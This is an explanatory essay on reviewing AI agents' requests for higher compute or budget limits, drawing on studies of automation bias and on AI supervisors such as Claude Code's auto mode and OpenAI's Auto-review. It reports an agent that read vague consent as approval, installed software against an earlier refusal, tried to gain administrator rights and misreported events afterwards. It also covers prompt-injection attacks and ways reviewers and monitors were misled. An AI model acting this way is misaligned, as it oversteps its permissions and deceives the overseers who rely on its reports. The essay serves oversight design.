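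Reviewers should still consider what agents tell them. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Those with the aid also underestimated it, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. A reviewer who is sceptical of agents in general may therefore still accept the request on the screen. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds.

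In a second experiment, Skitka tried several remedies on 144 students. Adding the word "Verify" to every recommendation, telling students that they must check each one, and giving the pilot a second crew member made no difference. When her team explained the two kinds of error beforehand, students followed bad advice 2.59 times out of six, compared with 3.84 times after ordinary instructions, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Adding "please review carefully" to the request form will probably achieve nothing, while a short training session might reduce how often reviewers follow bad advice without coming close to eliminating the problem.

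These percentages won't carry over directly, because the students had seconds to react while steering, and a budget reviewer has minutes and no competing manual task. But people also follow wrong advice in newer experiments. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed an automated aid's recommended manoeuvre in 56.6% of trials when it was wrong and 75.3% when it was right, so they caught some errors but not most. Making the aid more transparent didn't help. People followed wrong advice 60.6% of the time with the more transparent version and 51.3% with the less transparent one, a difference that could easily be chance.

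A longer explanation from the agent therefore isn't a safeguard. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) draw on earlier research, including a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, to argue that people rely too much on summaries they can't check. They recommend linking every claim to evidence the reviewer can open. In a budget request, the claim that "the experiment is nearly finished" should link to the results completed so far.

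### When the money is already spent

Most limit-increase requests arrive when an agent has used up its allowance without finishing the work. The earlier spending is a sunk cost and shouldn't affect the decision, though it is tempting to approve the request so that the spending won't have been for nothing.

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business school students play managers. Some chose which of two company divisions would receive research funds, learned whether their choice had turned out well or badly, and then decided how much more to invest in that division. Others made only the later decision, after someone else had made the first choice. Students committed the most money when they had made the first choice themselves and it had failed.

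Attempts to replicate this have had mixed results. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a failed attempt in 2021 and one with a mixed outcome in 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, reports partial support. The effect may be weaker than Staw's experiment suggested, or may depend on details that nobody has identified. It would be unwise to assume that every reviewer will approve more resources for failing work because of what has already been spent on it.

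An easy precaution is to have someone other than the person who started the project answer the request. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested this advice in a working organisation rather than with students and found conditional support for it. Mitchell and colleagues add that a reviewer who benefits from the agent's output has an incentive not to intervene. Both problems arise if the scientist who designed the experiment also answers the research agent's requests.

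The scientist usually knows best whether the result is worth having, but a colleague who didn't choose the experiment can still decide about the money. The scientist would first answer a single question, such as what the finished result would be used for and by when. This takes two people's time, so it makes sense for large or repeated requests but probably not for one of $30.

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake. Someone annoyed by an overrun may refuse the last $70 an experiment needs, even though the result would be well worth $70, to punish the agent for spending the first $1,000. In either case, the reviewer can ask whether the organisation would pay the remaining cost today for the finished result.

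Past spending belongs on the form because it is the best evidence of how accurate the agent's estimates are. If the agent expected an experiment to cost $200 and it has already cost $280, the reviewer should doubt the agent's estimate of the remaining cost. But the cost of finishing should come first, with past spending below it as a check. Nobody seems to have tested whether this order makes reviewers less influenced by sunk costs.

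### Consent has to name an amount

Even a reviewer with good information can grant something by accident. Cuadros and Maiga (2026), in *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent*, describe such a case at a university lab that used six AI agents for its daily work. The primary agent had recommended installing a new developer tool immediately, but a second agent, which reviewed its work, objected. The lab's principal investigator decided against the tool for the time being, and the second agent told the primary agent to stand down. The primary agent acknowledged the message.

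Six hours later, the investigator forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion, then asked whether the agent had any insights from the day. The agent described a real configuration problem and presented the tool as the solution. The investigator replied "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent answered "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and began without waiting for a reply. Within about nine minutes it had installed 107 components, overwritten its existing list of skills, and tried to run a command with administrator rights, which the system blocked. It stopped when the investigator noticed and told it to.

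This is one incident in a lab with few technical restrictions, and the person who built and ran the system helped analyse it, so it can't show how often agents misread consent. It also didn't involve a money limit. But an agent could misread the reply to a limit-increase request in the same way. Suppose the research agent reports in a chat that it is close to a result and will need a bit more compute, and its owner answers "great, keep going". The owner may have meant only that the results looked promising. Even if the owner meant to approve more spending, neither has mentioned an amount.

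Cuadros and Maiga recommend that software enforce structured authorization for irreversible actions, rather than leaving the agent to interpret a conversation. For a resource limit, the reviewer should approve by pressing a button that states the whole decision, such as "Add $85 for experiment 4, until the 30th", not by typing in a chat. The software then raises the limit by exactly that much. If the agent changes the amount or the purpose after the reviewer has read the request, the approval shouldn't apply and the reviewer should see the new version.

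The earlier refusal in this case was only a message, and the agent later treated it as out of date. A refused limit increase should therefore block the agent from asking again for the same purpose until something has changed, and any later request should show the refusal. It also helps to record what the reviewer meant by refusing. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users reject either a single action or a whole approach. A budget reviewer needs at least separate buttons for "not this amount" and "stop this experiment", because a plain "refuse" doesn't tell the agent whether asking for $50 an hour later would go against the reviewer's decision.

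The agent's later reports also show the risk of relying on an agent's account of what happened. Unprompted, it told the second agent that the installation had failed because a component was missing. When the researchers later questioned it in a structured way, it described the same events as a policy breach. Cuadros and Maiga reconstructed what happened from system logs instead.

### What a good request contains

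A reviewer needs to know how much the agent is asking for, why, how its usage compares with the plan, what it has produced, what it has received before, when the increase would end and what would be lost if the request were refused. The agent can draft some of this, but the rest has to come from the meter (software that records usage outside the agent's control) or another record the agent can't edit.

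| Item | Where it should come from | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amount, and the total limit it would create | The agent proposes the amount, and software works out the new total | "10% more" sounds smaller than it may be |
| Purpose | The agent, beside the owner's original instructions word for word | The reviewer can see whether the task has drifted |
| Spending so far against the original estimate | The meter, and an estimate saved when the task began | The agent could otherwise revise its estimate afterwards |
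| Progress | Finished runs, saved files or passed tests that software can count | "Almost done" is an opinion |
| Earlier increases and refusals | The approval log | The agent may leave them out |
| End date | Software that restores the baseline automatically | Otherwise somebody has to remember |
| Cost of refusing | The owner, plus a record of what the agent has saved | Only the owner knows whether a delay matters |

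The row on earlier increases also helps to prevent a ratchet.

The meter can report what experiment 4 has cost only if the software labels each rented machine with its experiment when the machine starts. Measurements can lag by hours, so the form should show when the meter last updated. If a figure is missing, the form should say "unknown" rather than let the agent's explanation stand in for it. Hossain and colleagues follow this rule in their system, which reports missing evidence separately from safe and forbidden actions.

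The agent's explanation is useful, but the reviewer should see the measured facts first. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested a simulated approver that relied on the agent's text, and found that a trusted display beside the text protected it only when the text was removed. The researchers designed the approver to rely on the text, so the result shows what happens when reviewers do this, but not how many do. Putting the agent's explanation below the measured facts, or behind a click, adds almost no work for the reviewer.

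### A poor request and a good one

The research agent has used its $1,000 on the 27th and wants $100 more. A poor request might read like this:

> I have reached my compute limit near the end of an important experiment. A small 10% increase would let me finish it. Without the increase, the month's work will be wasted.

This request omits what work remains, what it should cost, and whether the increase is permanent or only for this month. The words "important", "nearly" and "small" are the agent's judgments, and the last sentence draws the reviewer's attention to the money already spent. Nothing in the request is obviously wrong, so a busy reviewer might still approve it within seconds.

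A good request for the same $100 would look more like this:

For example, a reviewer might see that an agent wants to raise its monthly limit from $1,000 to $1,100 to finish the last 4 of 20 runs in experiment 4. The owner's instructions were to "Compare the two designs over 20 runs." The meter, updated 10 minutes ago, shows $720 spent on experiments 1 to 3 and $280 on experiment 4, against an original estimate of $200 for all 20 runs. The saved files show 16 finished runs, the latest from two hours ago, and no failed or repeated runs. The log shows no earlier increases this month and $180 in the previous three months, all temporary. The new increase would end when experiment 4 finishes or on the 30th, whichever comes first. If the reviewer refuses, the 16 finished runs stay saved and the agent can do the other 4 after the limit resets on the 1st, but the owner has noted that the team chooses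 between the designs on the 29th.

The first sixteen runs cost $280, or $17.50 each, so the last four should cost about $70. The agent has asked for $30 more than it seems to need. If the cost of a run varies as much as it does for coding agents, the last four have only about a one in ten chance of costing more than $85, so approving $85 until the 30th is reasonable. The experiment will cost about $350 instead of $200, which is worth asking the agent's owner about, but the reviewer can decide before having that conversation.

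The request also shows that the poor version was exaggerated. A refusal wouldn't waste the month's work, because three experiments are finished and most of the fourth is saved, but it would delay the last four runs by a few days. That delay would matter little without the meeting on the 29th. The meeting is the only fact that justifies spending the money this month, and the information about it had to come from the owner because meters don't record it.

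If the agent had instead been stuck since the 20th, restarting the same failed run, it might have sent the same poor request, word for word, because it believed the next attempt would work. But the good form of the request would have shown perhaps 9 of 20 runs finished, the latest a week ago, and $150 spent since then. A reviewer would probably refuse that request and ask somebody to look at the agent.

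### How well the remedies work

Hossain and colleagues come closest to testing such a form. They studied requests that look harmless but complete something the user has forbidden. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent, misled by instructions hidden in a supplier's note, copies the raw invoices into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient, so nothing in the request itself is suspicious.

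Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on requests they should have refused. Each volunteer used one of four screens. The fourth screen showed the same facts as the third, but it also linked the relevant earlier steps to the pending request and briefly described their combined effect, without indicating whether it broke the user's rules. The workload scores are the volunteers' own ratings on a standard questionnaire, and higher scores mean a heavier workload.

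| Screen | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

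Most of the improvement came simply from showing people the measured facts. Organising the facts around the consequence cut approvals of bad requests by another 8 points and saved a few seconds, but with 20 people per screen that gain might be chance. The adjusted estimate ranges from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point worsening. Of the requests whose problem depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 on each of the two fuller screens. These results are fairly good evidence for showing reviewers the measured facts, but weak evidence for any particular layout.

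The fuller screens also led people to approve fewer good requests, which matters when bad ones are rare. Suppose 10 requests in every 1,000 deserve refusal. At the rates in the table, replacing the short description with the consequence screen would stop about 3 more bad requests and block about 58 more good ones. If 100 in every 1,000 deserved refusal, it would stop about 31 more bad requests and block just over 50 more good ones. The fall in good approvals could be chance, since it comes from 7 decisions out of 120, and reviewers who rarely see a bad request may become less strict anyway. Still, a detailed form is useful mainly when most routine requests have already been filtered out. Letting doubtful reviewers ask a question instead of refusing should make their mistakes less harmful.

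A consequence screen also depends on the software behind it. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor identified 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and reported 6 as unknown. They haven't yet measured what reviewers do when the summary is wrong. A budget form carries an equivalent danger if it includes a line such as "expected cost to finish: $70". The line is convenient, and correct if the agent has been working normally, but it is also the kind of automated advice that Skitka's students followed when they shouldn't have.

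There is a case for having reviewers estimate the remaining cost themselves before they see the agent's request. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their own view before seeing an AI's recommendation, to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure they see. On a budget form, the reviewer would see that 16 of 20 runs are finished and have cost $280, then enter an estimate for the rest before seeing that the agent has requested $100. These estimates also leave a record that someone can examine later.

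Mitchell and colleagues list this remedy but don't test it. They rely partly on a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who found that interfaces designed to make people think before accepting an AI's answer can reduce overreliance. That experiment wasn't about budgets, and early evidence suggests that people may dislike such systems. Still, asking for an estimate suits budget requests because the reviewer only has to give one number, and the facts needed to work it out are on the screen. When those facts are missing, as in open-ended research where nobody can count the remaining steps, the reviewer would be guessing and the estimate would be much less useful.

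They also propose asking reviewers a pointed question at important moments, such as what assumption the approval rests on. For the research agent, a good answer might be "the team really will decide on the 29th", which the reviewer can then check. Nobody appears to have measured whether this helps with budget requests. Skitka's "Verify" label had no effect, but reviewers could ignore it, whereas they would have to answer a question. A more likely problem is that tired reviewers will paste the same answer every time.

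Mitchell and colleagues also suggest offering the reviewer several alternatives, rather than one recommendation to accept or reject. Here the form could offer $85 now, waiting until the 1st, or a comparison based on the 16 finished runs. This is also untested for budgets, but it takes little extra time and makes it harder to treat approval as the only way to be helpful.

The reviewer's time limits how many of these remedies an organisation can use together. The consequence screen took people about 17 seconds longer per decision than the short description, which is just under 6 minutes a day for 20 requests. An estimate might add 30 seconds per request, or 10 minutes a day. A written reason might add a minute, or 20 minutes a day if every request needed one. The figures for the estimate and the written reason are guesses, and real requests will be messier than the ones in the study. If the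 guesses are right, all three remedies would take about 36 minutes of the hour a day already assumed for 20 requests at 3 minutes each.

This effort is easy to overlook because it doesn't look like work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), most developers found supervising agents demanding even when their workload had fallen, and the researchers advise managers to leave enough time for it. A reviewer who has to fit requests in between other tasks will rush through any form.

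Reviewers may also get used to a good form, as the code reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* seem to have done with agents' work. The volunteers in the consequence study made only 12 decisions each, too few to show whether that would happen. The measured facts should be on every form because they have the best evidence behind them and take seconds to read. Estimates are worth asking for when the amount is large enough to matter, perhaps $50 or more for the research agent. Written reasons are worth asking for when an agent makes a second request for the same task. If reviewers rarely see these extra steps, they are less likely to fill them in without thinking.

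## Letting another AI system decide

An agent working overnight may reach its resource limit when no reviewer is awake. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes a research agent at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left its engineer three pull requests. A supervisor model could answer such an agent's request for a higher limit in seconds.

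A supervisor model also doesn't become less reliable as it reviews more requests. When Anthropic tested its classifier on dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 89% of them, while people refused 13.6%. Its block rate was the same late in a session as early on.

Before Anthropic released the classifier, a Nuro engineer built his own. A small model approved the actions it judged routine, which were about 90% of the total, and sent anything sensitive to a person. That split would suit a reviewer with time for 20 of 200 daily requests, if the model can tell which 180 are routine. Nobody seems to have tested this on limit-increase requests. The closest working examples are an AI manager in a small shop, which made decisions about money but not about limits, and the models that approve coding agents' actions.

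### A chief executive for an AI shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment in which Claudius, an agent based on the company's Claude model, ran a shop in its San Francisco office. Claudius lost money in the first phase, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes below cost. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs moved Claudius to newer models and gave it better tools, including a stock system that always showed what each item had cost.

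They also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which acted as CEO. It set sales targets and received Claudius's reports in a chat channel. In one message, it told Claudius that all financial decisions needed the CEO's approval and that no price could have a margin below 50%.

Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. The CEO refused over a hundred of Claudius's requests for lenient financial treatment of customers, but its approval rate was about 89%. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item rather than the part lost to a discount.

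Most of the requests may have been reasonable, so an 89% approval rate doesn't by itself show poor judgment. The move from discounts to refunds is more worrying. The CEO cut back on the discounts it had been brought in to stop, but much of the generosity returned as refunds, which cost more. Similarly, a supervisor model told to limit standing increases might approve a temporary increase every week. Anyone evaluating such a model should therefore add up its approvals of every kind.

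The shop did start to make money, though Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite the CEO. Nobody can isolate the CEO's effect because the models and tools had also improved and the staff had begun to tire of haggling. Anthropic gives more credit to procedure. Prompts made Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them, which led to higher prices and longer waits but more realistic promises.

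These were requests for leniency towards customers, and none was for a higher cap on Claudius's own spending. People still approved purchases, because Claudius had no access to a payment system. A supervisor model might find it easier to refuse a compute request, since refusing would not disappoint a customer. But Anthropic suspects that many of the agents' problems came from their training to be helpful, and a helpful model has an obvious reason to approve a little more money to finish useful work.

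### Two agents with the same blind spots

Anthropic notes that the CEO agent shared many of Claudius's weaknesses and blind spots, which makes sense because both ran on the same model. In one case, an engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The CEO called the idea brilliant and drafted terms for 400 pounds. Neither agent noticed a problem until a staff member pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

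Shared blind spots are particularly harmful in a supervisor model because many unjustified requests begin with a misjudgment by the agent. Suppose a supervisor model misjudges 10% of requests overall. If its mistakes were unrelated to the agent's, it would approve about 10 of every 100 unjustified requests. But if the agent wrongly believes that its next attempt will succeed, and the supervisor model makes the same mistake half the time, the supervisor will approve more than 50 of every 100. When unjustified requests are rare, these errors would barely affect its overall accuracy.

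Using a different model from the agent's to review requests should help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, and that the overlap is greater between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. The strongest available supervisor model may therefore be less independent than an organisation would like.

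Using a different type of system doesn't solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and two specialised decision models from different vendors graded work against written criteria. The two kinds of judge made many of the same errors. None of these studies involved budgets, but together they suggest that a supervisor model from another developer will catch more of an agent's mistakes, though not all.

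In coding, AI systems already often review work by agents from the same maker. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) examined agent-written pull requests that an AI system reviewed. The reviewer was the same product as the author in 95.7% of cases for GitHub Copilot and 76.5% for Devin, but only 0.5% for Claude Code. Different products can still run on the same model, so a buyer should ask the vendor which model does the reviewing.

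### What Claude Code's classifier sees and blocks

In Anthropic's "auto mode", a classifier replaces the user's approvals. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists the checks in order. The user's own rules apply first. Read-only actions and most edits inside the working folder then go ahead without review. The classifier, which currently runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, judges the rest.

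The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent's explanations could persuade a classifier to make a bad decision, and that hostile text on a web page could manipulate a classifier that read the results. When Anthropic included both, the classifier performed worse on a test set of overeager actions, in which an agent goes beyond what the user wanted.

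By default the classifier blocks mass-deleting cloud storage, sending out sensitive data, running code straight from the internet, changing live systems and granting access rights. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing, but the agent chose a role with full administrative control, and the classifier caught the mismatch.

It works in two stages: a quick filter that blocks when in doubt checks every action, and a slower stage that reasons in writing rechecks whatever the filter flags. Together they blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions and missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real overeager actions. The miss rate is a rough estimate because the sample is small, and both figures come from a version that ran on an older model.

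In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" might not have meant that the agent could overwrite the branch's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test, suggests that this weakness is serious when instructions are vague. When permissions were deliberately unclear, auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe actions, some of which were file edits that never reached the classifier.

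A supervisor model that approves budget increases would often have to interpret unclear consent. For example, "Get experiment 4 done this month" gives a purpose and a deadline but no spending limit, so the model could take it as consent to spend $85 or $850.

### When the classifier hands back to a person

After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the work. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user to decide. Approving the action turns auto mode back on. The user therefore reviews repeated blocks instead of routine actions.

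This shortens the queue, but the remaining decisions are harder. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, so many of the disputed actions will be harmless. A reviewer who notices this could start approving them out of habit.

The thresholds also suit coding better than budgets. A coding agent can take hundreds of actions in an hour, but an agent that makes four budget requests a day would need most of a day to be refused three times in a row and five days to be refused twenty times. For budgets, it would be better to involve a person at the second refusal for the same task. If the supervisor model gives no verdict, the limit should stay the same and the request should go to a person.

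Anthropic's evidence from real use favours auto mode. Among flagged sessions, 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious unrequested harm, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Damage at the level of deleting rows from a live database counted as serious.

The comparison covers only flagged sessions from accounts that had opted in to data use, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary work. Anthropic doesn't name the model that graded the harm. If it was a Claude model, it might overlook the same things as the classifier. Because users chose their own mode, the two groups may also have been doing different work. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions contain more work that can cause serious damage, and they would show more damage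 even if both kinds of review were equally good.

### How OpenAI's Auto-review differs

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works in a sandbox that restricts the files it can change and its access to the network. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, it asks for approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setting in which a second Codex agent answers these requests instead of the user. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because an approval does not change the sandbox.

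This is closer to a limit-increase request than auto mode is. The agent has reached a boundary, asks to cross it once, and faces the same boundary afterwards. A supervisor model for budgets could likewise approve $85 for one experiment and leave the monthly limit at $1,000.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of Auto-review with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 needed approval. Auto-review approved 713 and refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user after the other three, so the user was interrupted 3 times instead of 720. Auto-review also refused 90.3% of synthetic examples of overeager behaviour.

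Auto-review receives more information than Anthropic's classifier. Its record includes the agent's updates to the user and the results of the agent's actions, though not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can run read-only checks. This would be useful for budget requests, where a supervisor model's decision should take into account, for example, that the last twelve runs failed. The extra information also gives the agent, or hostile text in a result, more chances to mislead the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. They add that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless.

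For a comparison Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs ran 720 attacks that hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read. None succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against the latest Claude models with no reviewer, so most of the gap comes from the agents rather than the reviewers. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

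The two products also respond differently to repeated refusals. Auto-review stops the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. A user can override a refusal only for one retry of that exact action. Auto-review checks the retry too, and can refuse it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. Likewise, an agent's owner who overrides a budget refusal should be able to approve only one amount for one task.

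OpenAI recommends changing the sandbox's boundaries if too many routine actions need review, rather than teaching the reviewer to approve them. Likewise, if a supervisor model approves nearly every request from an agent, the agent's baseline limit is probably too low, and a person should decide whether to change it.

### Whether the work deserves more money

A supervisor model can do some of a budget reviewer's job. It can compare a request with the owner's instructions, much as the classifier compared billing access with the role the agent chose. It can also detect when an agent keeps restarting the same failed run, and do the arithmetic that cut the research agent's request from $100 to $85.

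The reviewing system would have had no record of the team's meeting on the 29th, however, unless the owner had written it down. It also can't determine from one agent's records whether another project needs the money more. A classifier can identify a destructive command largely from what the command does, but whether a task deserves more money depends on the organisation's priorities, which change without being recorded in the agent's files.

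Models also misjudge spending even when they have the relevant facts. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) gives agents a budget and tests whether they pay for expensive research only when a task needs it. On 115 tasks that did need it, GPT-5.4 rarely paid, even when the budget covered the cost. On 72 tasks that needed only cheap evidence, all three models tested spent more as the budget grew. These models were making their own spending decisions, not reviewing another agent's requests, and newer models may do better. But a supervisor model that made the same mistakes would refuse useful requests and approve wasteful ones.

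Supervisor models are better suited to tasks with a measurable result. Nuro's overnight agents try to improve scores on an evaluation suite, so the records show whether the last $100 helped. Open-ended research has no such score, so requests to raise its limits should go to a person.

The supervisor model needs the same measured facts as a human reviewer. Anthropic's classifier can ignore the agent's prose because a command shows what it will do, but a budget request needs to state a purpose. A form with fixed fields for the amount, the experiment and the number of remaining runs would supply this and leave the agent little room for persuasion. The supervisor and the requesting agent should have no open chat channel, because in Project Vend two AI agents, Claudius and the CEO, sometimes chatted all night and drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence".

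The supervisor model also needs a different job from the agent whose requests it reviews. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent trained to finish its task is under pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle, so a different agent should make the decision. The CEO in Project Vend had its own name and role, but it was also pursuing a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter. A supervisor model that is responsible for an experiment's results has a reason to approve more resources for it.

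### Limiting what the supervisor model may do

A written spending policy reduces how much the supervisor model has to guess. Anthropic and OpenAI both let customers add their own rules to a standard procedure. For the research agent, the policy might read:

> Approve a temporary increase only if the owner's instructions name the experiment, the files show a finished run since the last increase, and the amount is at most 25% above the measured cost of the remaining runs. Refuse if the last three runs ended in the same error. Send the request to the reviewer if any figure is missing or if it is for a standing increase.

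The model can check each condition. General encouragement is less effective, as the CEO's advice to "execute with discipline" showed, although Anthropic found that more forceful prompts eventually fixed some of its problems. The policy should also be written into the software's settings. Anthropic warns that auto mode can lose a restriction stated in conversation when the software condenses a long session, and advises users who need a guarantee to write a fixed rule.

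Some decisions need a rule that prevents the model from making them. Claude Code lets users mark actions that always require a person's approval, and Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, keeps its classifier from approving messages to other people. For budgets, standing increases are the obvious candidate for such a rule.

An organisation can also let the supervisor model refuse requests but not grant them, or grant them but not refuse them, and leave the rest to people. Suppose 20 of 200 daily requests are unjustified, and the model objects to 16 of those and, by mistake, to 9 of the 180 justified ones (these accuracy figures are invented). People would then review 175 requests a day if the model can only refuse, and 25 if it can only grant.

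| The supervisor model may | Unjustified requests it grants | Requests left for the reviewer | Reviewer's time at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse only | 0 | 175 | 8 hours 45 minutes |
| Grant only | 4 | 25 | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| Do both | 4 | Appeals only | Depends on appeals |

A model that can only refuse requests can't wrongly approve spending, but it saves the reviewer almost no time. It leaves them 175 requests, only 4 of them bad, and people tend to miss what they rarely see. A model that can only grant requests leaves the reviewer 25, of which 16 are bad. A model that does both would also refuse 9 good requests, and the agents' owners would have to notice and appeal.

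For large increases, it makes sense to let the model refuse requests but leave approval to a human reviewer, because there are few requests and a mistake matters more. The reviewer's screen shouldn't label the remaining requests as "passed", since a reviewer could read that as a recommendation. For small increases, the model can also approve requests, with a limit on the total increase it can grant.

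The simplest way to enforce that total is to give the supervisor model an allowance and take every increase out of it. *Concordat* already works like this when one agent delegates to another, and it doesn't let a child agent have unlimited use of any resource that is limited for its parent. An organisation with 50 agents might give its supervisor model $5,000 a month. Added to the $5,000 of small automatic increases that fixed rules can approve, this would cap unreviewed increases at $10,000, even if the model made mistakes. Each agent's hard ceiling would still apply.

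If the supervisor model got ten requests a day averaging $50 and approved them as readily as the CEO did, its $5,000 would last about 11 days. After that, every request would go to the reviewer, who should find out what the money bought before adding more. One allowance has to cover temporary increases, standing increases and one-off purchases. Otherwise the model could be strict about one kind and generous with another, just as the CEO was strict about discounts and generous with refunds.

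Only named people should be able to refill the allowance or edit the policy, and the software should check who they are. During a vote to name the CEO in Project Vend, a staff member persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had backed one name. Claudius then announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected actual CEO, and the people running the experiment had to restore the agent they had chosen as CEO.

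## How small increases can raise a limit unnoticed

Even a supervisor model that follows its policy, or a person who reads every form, can approve a series of small increases that add up to a limit nobody would have granted at once. Suppose the research agent has a limit of $1,000 a month and asks for 10% more every month. Each request comes with a decent reason, and the reviewer grants each one as a standing increase. The increases compound, so after twelve of them the limit is $1,000 × 1.1¹², or about $3,138 a month.

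| Request | Limit on the form | Increase requested | New limit | Total rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $1,000 | $100 (10%) | $1,100 | 10% |
| 2nd | $1,100 | $110 (10%) | $1,210 | 21% |
| 4th | $1,331 | $133 (10%) | $1,464 | 46% |
| 8th | $1,949 | $195 (10%) | $2,144 | 114% |
| 12th | $2,853 | $285 (10%) | $3,138 | 214% |

The limit has doubled by the eighth increase. An organisation that closely reviews only increases of 15% or more will not closely review any of these requests. The reviewers would have needed to see the figures in the last column, but a form that compares each request with the current limit leaves them out.

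Suppose each increase takes effect in the month the agent asks for it, and the agent spends everything it is allowed. The year then costs about $23,500, compared with $12,000 at the original limit. If the reviewers had granted twelve temporary increases instead, the limit would have returned to $1,000 after each one, every 10% increase would have been $100, and the year would have cost $13,200. Even if the agent never asks again, the monthly limit of $3,138 allows it to spend about $37,700 in the second year.

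A review threshold set as a percentage does little to prevent this. An agent with a $1,000 limit that asked for 14.9% more every month would stay under the 15% threshold each time and reach about $5,300 in a year. Smaller, more frequent requests also work, and an increase of 2% every week would bring the limit to $2,800 in a year. A threshold in dollars does somewhat better because the increases that stay under it don't grow with the limit. If reviewers looked closely at every increase of $100 or more, twelve increases of $99 would still more than double the limit, to $2,188. Neither kind of threshold caps the total unless the number of requests is also capped.

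Percentages also make the later requests look smaller than they are. The twelfth is for $285, more than a quarter of the original limit, but it appears on the form as 10%, just like the first. Reversing the increases is harder than making them, because returning from $3,138 to $1,000 takes a 68% cut, which will seem drastic even though no single increase did.

### What a ratchet needs

A limit can climb like this only if each increase stays in effect and nobody lowers the limit afterwards. The climb is hard to see because reviewers compare each request with the current limit and because different people answer the requests. Some of these four conditions matter much more than others, so it helps to consider what would happen without each one.

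If the increases were temporary, they would not compound. An agent that wanted $3,138 in December would have to ask for $2,138 on top of its $1,000, and the reviewer would see a request to triple the limit. The agent could still ask for and get an extra $100 every month, but that would cost $1,200 a year, and anyone who read the log would notice twelve identical requests. Forms such as the one from nOps make compounding more likely because they grant a standing increase unless the reviewer chooses otherwise.

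Limits would sometimes come down if somebody had a reason to ask for cuts, but usually nobody does. The agent's owner gains nothing by giving back allowance that might be useful later, and nobody complains to the reviewer that a limit is too high. With a shared budget, the owners of other agents do have a reason to object. Suppose five agents share a fixed budget of $5,000 a month. Raising the research agent's limit to $3,138 would leave the other four with about $465 each, and their owners would object long before that. They might not object to the first $100, though, so a shared budget probably slows the increases at first and stops them later.

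If reviewers compared each request with the original $1,000 limit, the second request would be a 21% increase and would cross the 15% threshold. The reviewer might still approve it, but would then be deciding that the agent should cost a fifth more than planned, a decision nobody makes when each request is compared only with the current limit. Comparing with the original limit stops working if the organisation quietly resets that baseline, for example by copying the current limits into next year's budget.

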